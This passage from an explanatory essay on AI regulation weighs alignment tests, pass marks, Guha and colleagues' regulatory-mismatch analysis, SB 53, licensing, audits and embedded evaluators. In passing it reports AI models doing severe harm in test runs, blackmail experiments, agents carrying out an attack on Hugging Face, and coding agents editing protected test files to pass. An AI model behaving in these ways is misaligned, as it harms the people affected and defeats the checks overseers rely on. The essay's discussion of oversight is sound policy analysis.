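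A definition based on Anthropic's intentions would settle that question, but the regulator would still need a test. Mythos 5 would probably have passed the audits Anthropic used before release. The exercise Anthropic built after the incidents would have revealed the problem in Mythos 5, but also in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which did severe harm in about a third of runs. If the regulator allowed severe harm in almost no runs, none of the three models could be sold, even though Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. If the limit were 50% of runs, the regulator would be certifying the two newer models as aligned.

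Choosing a sensible pass mark requires an estimate of how often real users would put the model in a similar position and how much damage the model would do. For a pass to be meaningful, the company also needs a training method that works outside the exercise. A company under pressure to release its model might instead train it on similar exercises until it passed, and the blackmail experiments suggest that this might not improve the model's behaviour elsewhere.

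The duty would also apply too late, because it would take effect only at release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a ban on releasing misaligned models would not have covered them. SB 53 deals better with unreleased models because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

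A narrower outcome rule could avoid many of these problems. For example, a regulator could forbid companies from selling a coding agent that edits protected test files in more than one task in 1,000. Inspectors could agree on what counts as a violation, and about 3,000 realistic trials without a violation would be enough to show compliance with 95% confidence. However, the rule would not cover other kinds of cheating.

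### Can governments carry out these rules?

A rule based on sound knowledge can still fail if nobody can carry it out. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) asks whether compliance with a proposed rule is possible, and whether it would reduce the harm the rule targets at a reasonable cost. The paper calls a rule that does not suit its target a "regulatory mismatch" and a rule that undermines another goal a "value conflict".

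Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as an example of a mismatch. In 2023, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained the names of four potential pandemic viruses and advice on making them. Some people responded by calling for limits on language models. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia and argued that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might do more good. They compare the alarm with the one over synthetic biology in 2010, when predictions of home-made plagues did not come true. Casper and colleagues' historical examples include no false alarm of this kind, though the 2010 case does not show that later warnings are also false.

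Guha and colleagues examine four kinds of regulation, which they define in a shorter version, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). The last column below gives a rule from 2025 or 2026 for each kind.

| Kind | What it requires | Main objections | Closest current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers give the public information about a system | Some information may be impossible to collect, and agencies may be unable to check the rest | SB 53's published reports |
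| Registration | Developers give information to the government | The criteria for registering may not track risk | SB 53's confidential summaries |
| Licensing | Developers need approval before they build or release a system | Standards are hard to define, and large companies may benefit at the expense of small ones | The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
| Auditing | Auditors verify that a system meets rules or standards | Criteria vary, auditors may depend on the companies that pay them, and audits are expensive | The White House Accord |

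The objection about criteria applies to the computing thresholds in European and Californian law. A company could train three models with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each and combine their answers. Together they would have used nearly three times California's threshold, but none would count as a frontier model. SB 53 closes a different loophole by counting the computing power used for later training of the same model.

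Limited government expertise also constrains regulation. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs. They doubt that a single new AI agency would help, because many existing agencies already regulate AI in their own fields. They also warn that companies may support licensing to keep out competitors.

Guha and colleagues propose modest remedies. They recommend that governments collect reports of harmful incidents, oversee private auditors, strengthen existing agencies, and admit that some goals conflict. SB 53 partly follows the recommendations on incident reports and existing agencies, since it sends the reports to an office that already existed. The accord has private auditors but lacks a public body to oversee them, such as the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Guha and colleagues fear that audits may become "rubber stamps"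 without that oversight.

Events since 2024 have answered some of their objections. They expected a licensing system to take months or years to set up, but the Commerce Department stopped two models ten days after the June order. But it had no published criteria for doing so, and the lack of clear criteria was one of their main concerns. Britain's AI Security Institute has also shown that a government can employ people able to test frontier models, although its cybersecurity tests let Mythos 5 affect real organisations.

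Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It rejects the idea that governments lack the means to do this, arguing that they "need not build this capacity from scratch" because they can use the standards and expertise that industry already has. This would address the shortage of staff but make governments more dependent on the companies they are testing, which Guha and colleagues identify as a route to regulatory capture. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in how the rules turn out.

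### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside assessors now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope may matter more than the redactions. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not report how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour, because that was not among the agreed questions.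 A delay also matters if customers are already using the model.

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that American regulators place in large banks. Those examiners usually keep their findings confidential, but they report to an agency that can order a bank to change. METR can publish its findings, subject to the redactions, but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. The new terms still give METR more access and independence than it had when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report.

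### Evidence on compliance and effects

There is little basis yet for judging whether these rules make AI safer. The accord's first deadline is at the end of December 2026, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Outsiders cannot check compliance with the American framework because it is secret.

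Starting in January 2027, California must produce an annual summary of critical incidents. The summary will be anonymized, and the reports behind it are exempt from the state's public records law. Even an empty summary would be hard to interpret, because the law's definition leaves out incidents as serious as Anthropic's. A rise in reports could mean models were behaving worse or developers had become better at noticing incidents.

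The clearest effect so far came from the export controls, which kept two models off the market for nearly three weeks. That shows the government can delay a release, but not that the delay prevented any harm. Published documents have had a smaller effect. In 2026, METR was able to argue that Anthropic's February risk report did not support one of its own conclusions, but only because Anthropic had put its reasoning in writing.
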